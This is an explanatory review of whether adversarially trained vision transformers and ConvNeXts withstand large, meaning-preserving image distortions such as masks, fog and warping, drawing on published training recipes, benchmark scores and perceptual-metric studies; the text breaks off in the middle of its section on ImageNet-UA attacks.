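# Do adversarially trained vision transformers and ConvNeXts resist large, meaning-preserving image distortions?

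## What is a large, meaning-preserving distortion, and how does it differ from a small perturbation?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers fit its weights (the numbers inside it) to many labelled photographs, then measure how often it labels new ones correctly. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to the pixels too faint for a person to notice could make accurate classifiers fail. Many researchers have since tried to prevent this, mainly through adversarial training. Each step of adversarial training alters the images to raise the classifier's loss, a numerical measure of its error, and then adjusts the weights to fit the altered images.

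The alterations used in adversarial training are nearly always small. Fog, a twenty-degree rotation or an overlaid grid of circles changes a photograph a great deal, but a person can still name what is in it. Such a change is called a semantic-preserving distortion, which can be any size as long as people still give the image its original label. Whether training against small changes also helps against large ones depends on the model, how one measures size, and who decides whether the original label still applies.

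### ImageNet, vision transformers and ConvNeXts

The usual test bed is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfinch and hermit crab. Researchers commonly resize and crop each photograph to 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score.

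*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, directly to images. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224×224 image yields 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector, or token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens from their contents and updates each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first block onwards.

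ConvNeXt, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, belongs to the older family of convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine more distant parts of the image as the network shrinks its feature grid. ConvNeXt keeps this structure from ResNet, long the standard convolutional network, and adds design choices from transformers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) places ViT, which uses only attention, and ConvNeXt, which uses only convolution, at opposite ends of the range of modern architectures. Both normally begin with a PatchStem, which cuts the image into separate patches. Designers can replace it with a ConvStem, which consists of several small overlapping convolutions.

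A vision transformer or ConvNeXt is robustified only if its makers have trained or modified it to keep its accuracy under distortion. Pre-training on a very large image collection does not count, though papers often don't make this distinction clear.

### How small perturbations became the standard

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from an image x that the model f correctly labels as y and looks for a change δ, with size below a radius ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. The threat model specifies which changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. An unseen attack is one of a type that the model's makers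 did not use in training.

Size here means a norm of the pixel differences. The general formula, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give it, is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three cases matter for ImageNet, and Singh and colleagues test at the following radii:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. The radius is 4/255, so every value may move by four brightness levels out of 255.
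- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. The radius is 2.
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the absolute changes. The radius is 75.

These sets overlap, but none contains another. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ radius produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6, three times the ℓ2 radius. Changing a single value from black to white stays well within the ℓ2 radius but far exceeds the ℓ∞ radius.

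Clean accuracy is the percentage of undistorted test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, usually AutoAttack, a fixed set of four norm-bounded attacks. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the percentage of initially correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

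Limiting perturbations to a small norm had three advantages. It isolated a surprising failure. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. It also made errors simple to search for, since an algorithm can follow the gradient of the loss and clip the result back to the allowed radius. Finally, it removed the need for human judges. If a change is too small to alter what a person would call the image, the original label still applies and a computer can do all the scoring. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that they used these norms largely because earlier work had, and that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

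### Why a norm bound does not capture meaning

A slightly rotated or shifted image can look the same to people and still fall outside a norm bound, so the bound is not a necessary condition for similarity. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures two such cases on 32×32 photographs, a dog and a horse, that remained plainly recognisable. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and at least one value changed by 0.87 or more out of 1. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that norms differ from human perception because they count all pixels alike, whereas people rely more on some pixels, such as those along edges.

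Limiting the size of a perturbation would be sufficient to preserve meaning if every image within the bound kept its meaning. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people, showing separate groups the original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. On handwritten digits, editing about 4.5% of the pixels cut people's accuracy from 95% to 3%. On small photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 57% at an ℓ2 distance of 6, and from 91% to 36% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1.

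Those radii, though, are much larger than the standard ImageNet bounds. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is more than six times the usual 4/255, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 spread over 3,072 values is about twenty times larger per value than the ImageNet radius of 2. The study therefore does not show that the standard ImageNet bounds allow changes of meaning. For large distortions, it matters more that a small distance is not necessary for preserving meaning, since the standard bounds exclude nearly all the distortions that leave an image recognizable to a person.

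Suppose a mask is blended at 50% opacity over half the pixels of a 224×224 image, and that the mask and image differ by 0.5 in all three colour values of each covered pixel. Blending at opacity α moves each covered value by α times that difference, here 0.25. The mask covers 75,264 of the image's 150,528 values, so the ℓ2 change is 0.25 × √75,264, or about 69.

| Norm | Size of the mask | Usual radius | Ratio |
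|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 (about 64/255) | 4/255 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | about 69 | 2 | 34 |
| ℓ1 | about 18,800 | 75 | 251 |

If the differences vary around their average of 0.5, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes are larger than they would be if every difference were 0.5. At 20% opacity, which many viewers would call faint, the same mask still has an ℓ2 size of about 27.

An ε large enough to include the mask would also include changes that replace the object in the image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet picture with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry at 22. Both distances are less than a third of the mask's, on the same pixel scale and at a similar resolution. A model that labeled the original picture "goldfinch" and never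 changed its answer within a radius of 69 would also label the pineapple picture "goldfinch".

Tramèr and colleagues found this error on handwritten digits, where models can be robust at large radii. One defence had a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. The researchers hand-edited 50 digits within that limit and asked people to label the results. The model agreed with the people on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it was based on the original labels, which no longer applied once the edits had turned the digits into other digits. Nobody has shown the effect at comparable strength on ImageNet because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, no ImageNet model is yet robust enough for it to appear.

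### What an attacker actually needs

Much of the research on small-norm perturbations was motivated by security, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers it described. They classified attackers by the inputs an attacker may submit. Under the strictest rule, the attacker may make only changes that no person could detect. A looser rule allows any change that preserves the content; for example, a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Still looser rules allow the attacker to build an input from scratch, provided that it looks unsuspicious or carries some payload, such as an advertisement in a spam image. In the loosest case, the attacker may submit any input.

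Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real-world example of the strictest rule. Their example of the content-preserving rule is a pirate who gets a stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers tolerate the distortion because they can still watch the fight. The critique applies to work motivated by security, and they accept that small perturbations may be worth studying for other reasons.

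In CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, the website distorts the image and the attacker uses the classifier, which reverses the usual roles. Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through the Mask*, took their geometric masks from hCaptcha, a CAPTCHA service. They allowed masks that were easy to see, as long as people could still solve the puzzles.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit on image changes. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image. An attack would succeed if every human judge called the image an unambiguous bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse. One such error would break the defence, and the first defence to remain unbroken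 for 90 days would win the large prize. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images.

Because the design gives up the norm, people must judge every attack, and the task has to shrink to two classes that nobody confuses. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), a ResNet-50 trained with a variant of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, reached 95% accuracy on this dataset at 80% coverage, meaning that it could decline a fifth of the images. The attacks included rotations, resizing and more than 17 common corruptions. A two-class result for a ResNet is weak evidence of how well a vision transformer would resist such attacks when choosing among 1,000 classes.

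### The families of large distortion

Large distortions differ in what they alter, in what an attacker can adjust, and in the point at which the label gives way.

| Family | What changes | What an attacker can adjust | Where the label fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlays and occlusion | Shapes, grids or stickers tint or hide parts of the picture | Position, shape, opacity | The overlay hides the detail that identifies the object |
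| Weather | Fog, snow or rain lies over the scene | Density, placement of flakes or haze | The object disappears |
| Geometry | The picture turns, shifts, shrinks or warps | Angle, offset, displacement of each pixel | The object leaves the frame, or its orientation carries meaning, as with 6 and 9 |
| Colour | Hue, saturation or contrast shifts | Direction and strength, sometimes by region | Colour defines the class |
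| Style | A drawing or painting takes the place of the photograph | Little, unless software restyles a given photograph | The drawing omits what separates similar classes |
| Generated images | A generative model produces a new picture | The generator's inputs | No original label exists, so people must supply one |

Some attacks fit more than one of these rows. Fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers are overlays, but they also have to work on a physical object under changing light. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists both among attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically. Researchers also disagree about whether visibility is a flaw in an attack. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) faults two colour attacks, one that shifts hue and saturation and one that recolours regions within natural ranges, because people easily notice the result. That criticism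 is fair if the attack is meant to be hidden, but visibility has no bearing on whether the image's correct label stays the same.

### Worst-case and average-case distortions

Researchers can use any of these families in two kinds of test. In an average-case test, they choose the distortion at random or fix it in advance, without reference to the model, for example by rotating each image by a random angle or applying the same mask to every image. In a worst-case test, an algorithm searches the distortion's parameters separately for each image until the model errs.

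Suppose a model labels every test photograph correctly at 95 out of 100 angles and wrongly at the other five. Its average-case accuracy under rotation is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because a search over the angles finds a wrong label for every photograph. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average-case accuracy over the same range of distortions, so a model that fails on random rotations also fails on chosen ones, but the reverse does not hold. This relationship also does not carry over to a different range of distortions. A model might stay accurate under an exhaustive search through light fog and still fail under one fixed, dense overlay.

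The two tests also require different defences. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of images, which the defender can sample and train on. Brown and colleagues used three fixed attacks in their contest's warm-up round, and predicted that many defences would beat those three but fail to generalise to any others. High accuracy on a mask seen in training is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

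### How to establish that the meaning survived

The direct way to check whether a distortion preserves meaning is to ask people. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label 100 digits each, half of them untouched, and accepted a new label when at least 70% agreed on it. The untouched digits served as a check on the labellers, who were unanimous on 98 of 100. Brown and colleagues required unanimity. A stricter threshold removes borderline images, which makes any remaining model error harder to blame on an ambiguous image. The list of labels also matters, because people may still recognise a dog under a heavy mask but not its breed, which ImageNet labels require.

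Human labelling is slow and costs money, so many papers instead compute a similarity score between the original and the distorted image. An older score, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave only 0.36 out of 1 to the slightly moved horse and its original, but 0.89 to two pictures of different animals. The most common learned score, LPIPS, compares the activations inside a convolutional network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS as an approximation, on the grounds that nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently.

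There is decent evidence that LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity on ordinary images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found it a good stand-in for human annotators on two matching tasks. LPIPS does much worse under adversarial attack. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs pairs that people see as different but LPIPS scores as close, and pairs that people see as similar but LPIPS scores as far apart. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often overturn the scores of such metrics without changing human judgements.

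Whether two images look similar is a different question from whether they share a label. BAPPS, the standard collection of human similarity judgements, contains about 484,000 of them (*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, 2026). In its main task, people see a reference patch and two distorted versions and choose the version closer to the reference, without having to say what the patch depicts. A drawing of a goldfinch may look very unlike a photograph of one, but people would still recognise it as a goldfinch.

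Tramèr and colleagues prove that no score can fully avoid this problem. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled image per class would be enough to classify every other image by its nearest match. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task itself. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, accepts this limitation and treats the best available encoders and metrics as proxies for human judgement.

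For the geometric masks, Jabary and colleagues used a score that weights SSIM at 35%, LPIPS at 25%, peak signal-to-noise ratio at 25% and cosine similarity at 15%. The signal-to-noise ratio is calculated from the mean squared pixel difference, so a quarter of the score is a transformed ℓ2 distance. They ran no detailed human evaluation and recommended one for later work, so the claim that people can still read the images at the higher opacities rests on the researchers' own visual judgment.

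## How are vision transformers and ConvNeXts adversarially trained, and how robust do they become?

Adversarial training within a norm bound is an optimisation problem, which Singh and colleagues write as

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ are a training image and its label. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any change δ within the radius ε can cause on one image. Training looks for the weights that make the sum of these worst losses as small as possible. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here.

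### One training step

For ℓ∞ training at a radius of 4/255, one step goes as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of labelled images and holds the weights fixed.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For every value, the gradient's sign gives the direction that raises the loss.
3. It moves every value by a set amount in that direction.
4. It projects the result back into the ball of allowed changes, by clipping each change to between −4/255 and 4/255 and each pixel value to between 0 and 1.
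5. It repeats the gradient, move and projection for the chosen number of attack steps.
6. It computes the loss on the altered images, still with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a move as large as the radius. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500 and the gradient there is positive. The first move takes the value to 0.516, the edge of the allowed range. If the gradient is still positive, the second move overshoots and the projection returns the value to 0.516. If the gradient has changed sign, the value goes back to 0.500. For an ℓ2 bound, the projection instead shrinks the change to the whole image until its length is at most ε.

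### Cost and failed runs

Each attack step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much compute as standard training. Singh and colleagues count the same way, estimating that 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with two attack steps take about as much compute as 75 epochs with one step or 37.5 with three. Wang and colleagues cite an overall range of 3 to 30 times the compute needed to train a standard model.

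Adversarial training can also fail when combined with heavy data augmentation (strong random edits to the training images). Singh and colleagues report that earlier researchers saw vision transformers collapse and ConvNeXt training diverge with this combination. Singh and colleagues also failed when they tried to train a ConvNeXt this way from random weights.

Training with a one-step attack can cause what Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The model learns to resist only the change that a single gradient step produces. Its accuracy under the training attack stays high, while its accuracy under a multi-step attack falls to nearly zero, sometimes within an epoch. The training loss doesn't reveal this, so researchers have to test the model with a stronger attack during training. One-step training doesn't always cause catastrophic overfitting.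 After 50 epochs of it, a small ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues kept 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, where a model that had overfitted in this way would have scored near zero. The version trained with a two-step attack kept 47.5%.

### The recipe of Singh, Croce and Hein

Singh and colleagues train with two attack steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They start from a standard model trained on ImageNet, which has no robustness but a low loss on clean images, and this makes the first stage of adversarial training easier. Starting from a stronger model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset brought no further benefit.

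The good start lets them use heavy augmentation from the beginning, even for small models. Their mix includes RandAugment (random edits such as rotations and colour shifts), MixUp (blending two images), CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) and Random Erasing (blanking out a rectangle). The training therefore includes mild, random versions of several large distortions. If a model trained this way later does well on rotated or partly covered photographs, adversarial training may not be the reason.

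They also replace the PatchStem with a ConvStem. For a ViT, four convolutions each halve the width and height of the grid, so a 224×224 image still becomes 14×14 tokens. ConvNeXt starts from smaller 4×4 patches, so it needs only two convolutions. The change adds almost no parameters.

Singh and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time to separate their effects. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, then under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks at the usual radii. The models were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. T and S stand for the tiny and small versions, which have 22 to 29 million parameters.

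| Training (each row adds to the one above) | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | ViT-S | ViT-S + ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0 / 37.1 / 28.9 / 8.8 | 64.2 / 37.6 / 40.2 / 18.6 | 61.5 / 31.8 / 35.5 / 15.1 | 62.8 / 34.4 / 39.2 / 20.4 |
| Start from a trained standard model | 69.4 / 41.6 / 42.4 / 18.9 | 69.1 / 42.2 / 42.4 / 19.7 | 66.8 / 39.1 / 34.5 / 12.6 | 71.2 / 44.3 / 47.1 / 23.2 |
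| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 46.5 / 38.1 / 14.9 | 69.1 / 47.5 / 47.8 / 24.6 | 65.2 / 39.2 / 37.3 / 16.2 | 69.9 / 44.0 / 47.1 / 25.9 |
| 300 epochs | 72.4 / 48.6 / 38.0 / 14.9 | 72.7 / 49.5 / 48.4 / 24.5 | 69.2 / 44.0 / 37.5 / 15.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 / 50.4 / 26.7 |

In the last row, the ConvStem adds less than one point to ConvNeXt-T under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but about ten points under each unseen attack. ViT-S gains four points under ℓ∞ and about twelve under the others.

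The benefit is less uniform than the last row suggests. In the second row, both ConvNeXts have 42.4% ℓ2 accuracy. Heavy augmentation lowers this for the PatchStem model and raises it for the ConvStem model, so the stem's value in ConvNeXt depends on the rest of the recipe. The comparison is also confounded by extra training. Singh and colleagues gave their ConvStem models an extra 100 epochs of standard training before adversarial training, because no ready-made standard models with a ConvStem existed. This cannot explain the ConvStem's benefit in the first row, where every model started from random weights.

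The ConvStem's effect also depends on model size. Among base-size models (about 87 million parameters) trained for 50 epochs, it raises ConvNeXt's ℓ2 accuracy only from 48.5% to 50.1%. It raises the ViT's ℓ2 accuracy from 52.1% to 54.4% but lowers its ℓ1 accuracy from 33.1% to 31.2%.

Singh and colleagues also quote 50.2% robust accuracy for a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem trained with three attack steps. The version in the table was trained with two and reached 49.5%. Among their best base-size models, the ConvNeXt leads the ViT by about one and a half points under ℓ∞ (56.3% to 54.7%), but the ViT leads by about seven under ℓ2 (56.3% to 49.4%) and eight under ℓ1 (32.1% to 23.6%).

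### A lighter recipe

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal had instead found, according to Singh and colleagues, that robust transformers did better with weak augmentation: random crops, horizontal flips and colour jitter. They added a large weight decay, which penalises large weights, and raised the attack radius gradually at the start of training. They trained for 110 epochs with a single attack step. Their main architecture was XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutions.

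Under the ℓ∞ attack seen in training, a ConvNeXt-T with a PatchStem reaches 48.6% accuracy with the newer, heavier recipe and 44.4% with the lighter one. The lighter recipe does better under the unseen attacks, with 45.3% under ℓ2 and 21.8% under ℓ1, compared with 38.0% and 14.9% for the heavier recipe. The two runs differ in length, attack steps, starting weights and augmentation, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Still, the heavier recipe's gain of about four points under ℓ∞ comes with a loss of about seven under each unseen attack, which shows that a ranking by ℓ∞ accuracy is a poor guide to robustness against other attacks.

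### Training on a billion images

All of those models learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Wang and colleagues tested adversarial training on about a thousand times as many, using a method they called AdvXL. To keep the computation manageable, they split training into two stages. In the long first stage, the model trains on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels or less, under a weak attack of one or two steps. In the short second stage, it trains on full-size images under a three-step attack. The second stage is essential, and for a base-size ViT it raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 39.3% to 52.5%.

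Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues use the loss from CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP's training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. In AdvXL, the text encoder stays frozen while the attack alters the image to weaken its match with the caption, and the image encoder learns to restore that match.

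Increasing model size alone helped little. On ImageNet, going from a large to a huge ViT raised accuracy under the 20-step attack by 0.2 points. Training the large ViT on the more varied ImageNet-21k instead, with the same number of training samples, added 1.4 points. The large gains came from increasing model size, data and training length together, up to a ViT-g with one billion parameters that processed 5.12 billion samples from a web collection. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0% for ℓ∞, 70.4% for ℓ2 and 46.7% for ℓ1. The previous best AutoAttack accuracies were 59.6%, 56.2% and 33.8%.

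Part of the gain on the unseen norms may come from image resolution. Enlarging a picture spreads the same visible change over more pixels, which increases the change's ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes, so a fixed radius covers only fainter changes. For example, one ConvNeXt-L that Wang and colleagues list has 47.0% ℓ2 accuracy at 224×224 pixels and 56.2% at 320×320, with the same weights. They finished training their ViT-g at 336×336, and if they tested it at that size, its ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures are not directly comparable with those of models tested at 224×224. The ℓ∞ record does not have this problem, because extra pixels give an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change.

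The ranking of the architectures also changed at this scale. When trained on ImageNet alone with the same two-stage recipe, a base-size ConvNeXt scored 54.2% under the 20-step attack and a ViT scored 52.5%. Among large models trained with an extra 400 million web images, the ViT led by 62.2% to 58.5%. This is some evidence that ViTs scale better, but it is not a clean test, because model size and data changed together and Wang and colleagues had centred their work on ViTs.

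### The record in 2026

Most researchers compare ℓ∞ scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that offers downloadable models and runs AutoAttack on a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet images. The scores below come from a copy of its model table that was on PyPI, the Python package index, in May 2026, except for those in the last row, which Wang and colleagues measured. The copy does not include AdvXL.

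| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12, lighter recipe | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2023 | Swin-L with MIMIR pre-training | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The best ConvNeXt in the PyPI copy scores 58.5%, and the best plain ViT, Singh and colleagues' ConvStem ViT-B, scores 54.7%. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0%.

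These records are older than the date on the copy. The newest ImageNet ℓ∞ entries come from 2024 papers, and Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks software repositories, recorded in September 2025 that RobustBench's code had last changed that March. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers had submitted by 2024 than of what is possible in 2026. Researchers still use the same models, though. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) chose the 2023 Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as leading robust classifiers. Both had been trained for 300 epochs with a three-step attack.

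Small gaps between the top models on the leaderboard mean little. The two leading Swin-L models differ by 0.12 percentage points, or six images out of 5,000. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for the second model on a random sample of 1,000 images, almost three points above its leaderboard score.

### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

Since 2024, much of the work on robust vision transformers has moved to CLIP-type encoders, because making one encoder resistant to attacks could protect the many tasks that use it. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of the class names, and multimodal language models use such encoders to process images.

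The approach that needs less computation is to fine-tune a finished CLIP encoder adversarially on ImageNet. For *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this took about ten hours on one A100 graphics processor for a base-size ViT, and about six days on four of them for a large one. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that such short fine-tuning causes large drops in accuracy on clean images. Its alternative, ΔCLIP, applies the attack from the start of CLIP's own pre-training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares frozen encoders. On one benchmark, a language model with standard CLIP scores 75.5 on clean images and 0 under the harsher of two ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. With FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder, it scores 67.1 and 19.1. With a CLIP-type AdvXL encoder, which had long adversarial training on web-scale data, it scores 72.4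 and 37.6. The longer training thus preserves more clean performance and gives more robustness than short fine-tuning, but it requires far more computation.

Scores for these encoders need more careful reading than RobustBench scores because the field has no equally settled test. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* finds that attacks run in 16-bit arithmetic are much weaker than the same attacks in 32-bit arithmetic, so a model tested in 16 bits looks more robust than it is. Its own evaluation uses two of AutoAttack's loss functions instead of the full set of attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) finds that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP often does worse than standard CLIP on images that vary naturally, which is a first sign of a limit that matters for large distortions.

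### What transfer between norms can show

Models trained against ℓ∞ changes vary widely in how well they resist ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, and a short calculation shows how that is possible. Near a given image, the loss is roughly linear in the pixel values. If g is its gradient, the most that an attack can add to the loss is

- ε Σ|gᵢ| under an ℓ∞ bound,
- ε √(Σgᵢ²) under an ℓ2 bound,
- ε max|gᵢ| under an ℓ1 bound.

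A model can resist the attack it trained on and still depend heavily on a few pixels. For example, two models could both have loss gradients whose absolute values sum to 1, with the first model's gradient spread evenly over all 150,528 image values and the second's over only 1,000. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 would add 0.016 to either model's loss, so ℓ∞ training would not favor one over the other. An ℓ2 attack at radius 2 would add 0.005 to the first model's loss and 0.063 to the second's, and an ℓ1 attack at radius 75 would add 0.0005 and 0.075. This calculation assumes that losses are linear, which real ones are not, and it does not show which architectures end up in which state.

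In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) measured the differences on 1,000 images. They also tried three attacks that limit how many pixels change but not how far each pixel changes: 100 scattered pixels, a 16×16 patch, and a two-pixel-wide frame around the edge. All the models were trained only against ℓ∞ changes. DeiT-S is a small ViT with a more efficient training method. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

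| Attack | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 68.9 | 66.4 | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 36.7 | 35.6 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| ℓ2 | 19.2 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 30.6 |
| ℓ1 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 pixels | 6.6 | 24.5 | 20.8 | 16.4 |
| Patch | 16.3 | 21.4 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Frame | 24.3 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 18.7 |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S have almost the same accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but DeiT-S is twice as accurate under ℓ2 and more than five times as accurate under ℓ1. The first layers account for some of this difference, but their effect doesn't follow a simple rule. Croce and Hein raised a ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% by replacing its usual first layers with a PatchStem, whereas Singh and colleagues improved ConvNeXt by removing its PatchStem.

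The patch attack is the closest these experiments come to a large distortion. A 16×16 patch covers only 0.5% of the picture and rarely hides what the picture shows, but it is plainly visible, and its ℓ2 size can reach about 28, fourteen times the usual radius. Standard versions of DeiT-S, XCiT-S and ResNet-50 keep at most 4.1% accuracy against it, so training on faint changes does help against a conspicuous one. The help is partial, since ConvNeXt-T still misclassifies more than two thirds of the images it gets right without the patch. How well a model's robustness transfers between norms also doesn't predict its robustness to patches well. ConvNeXt-T is far behind DeiT-S under ℓ2 and ℓ1 but level with it against patches, and it is the weakest of the four models against frames.

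A model that scores well against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks has learned more than how to resist changes of at most four brightness levels per value, but these scores don't establish that it resists fog or an overlaid grid, because the attacks, though unseen in training, are still small. An ℓ2 radius of 2, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by little more than one level out of 255, and an ℓ1 radius of 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white.

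Resistance also fades quickly outside the training radius. The base-size ConvNeXt with a ConvStem that Singh and colleagues trained at 4/255 has 56.1% accuracy at that radius, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raise accuracy at that radius only to 33.2% and lower clean accuracy by four points. A half-opaque mask can change the values it covers by 64/255. These results don't show how the model would do on such a mask, because nobody has searched the mask's pixels for the most harmful pattern, and a regular grid may do far less damage than an optimised change of the same size. Finding out requires testing on large distortions themselves, as in ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that optimises fog, snow and warping against the model.

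## Does that robustness extend to optimised fog, snow, warping and other unseen attacks?

Adversarial training against faint changes raises accuracy under most of the attacks in ImageNet-UA, but the best adversarially trained transformer in the benchmark's main results still classifies only about a quarter of the attacked images correctly.

ImageNet-UA exists in two versions, and their scores are not comparable. Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced the first in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They tested ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and chose six attacks that a model must not have seen in training. In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title, with more attacks, a new score, and models for all 1,000 classes, including vision transformers and ConvNeXts. An archive also lists the rewritten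 paper as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

### How the attacks work

An ordinary norm-bounded attack changes the pixels directly. Most ImageNet-UA attacks instead change the settings of a small program that draws a distortion on the image. Kaufmann and colleagues write the distorted image as A(x, δ), where x is the original, A is the drawing program and δ is its settings. They limit the size of the settings, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, but not the size of the pixel change. They optimise the settings with PGD, the attack used in adversarial training, starting from random settings and redrawing the image at every step. The drawing program is differentiable, so PGD can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the settings. The main attacks of the 2023 version take between 80 and 100 steps.

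Elastic warps the picture. Its settings are an arrow V(i, j) for each pixel, and a Gaussian filter smooths the arrows so that neighbouring pixels move together. The pixel at (i, j) takes the original image's value at (i, j) + V(i, j). If the arrow at (100, 100) is (1.5, 0), the new value there is the average of the original values at (101, 100) and (102, 100). Where a white object meets a black background, a shift this small can change a pixel value by the full range from 0 to 1, although the picture looks only slightly bent.

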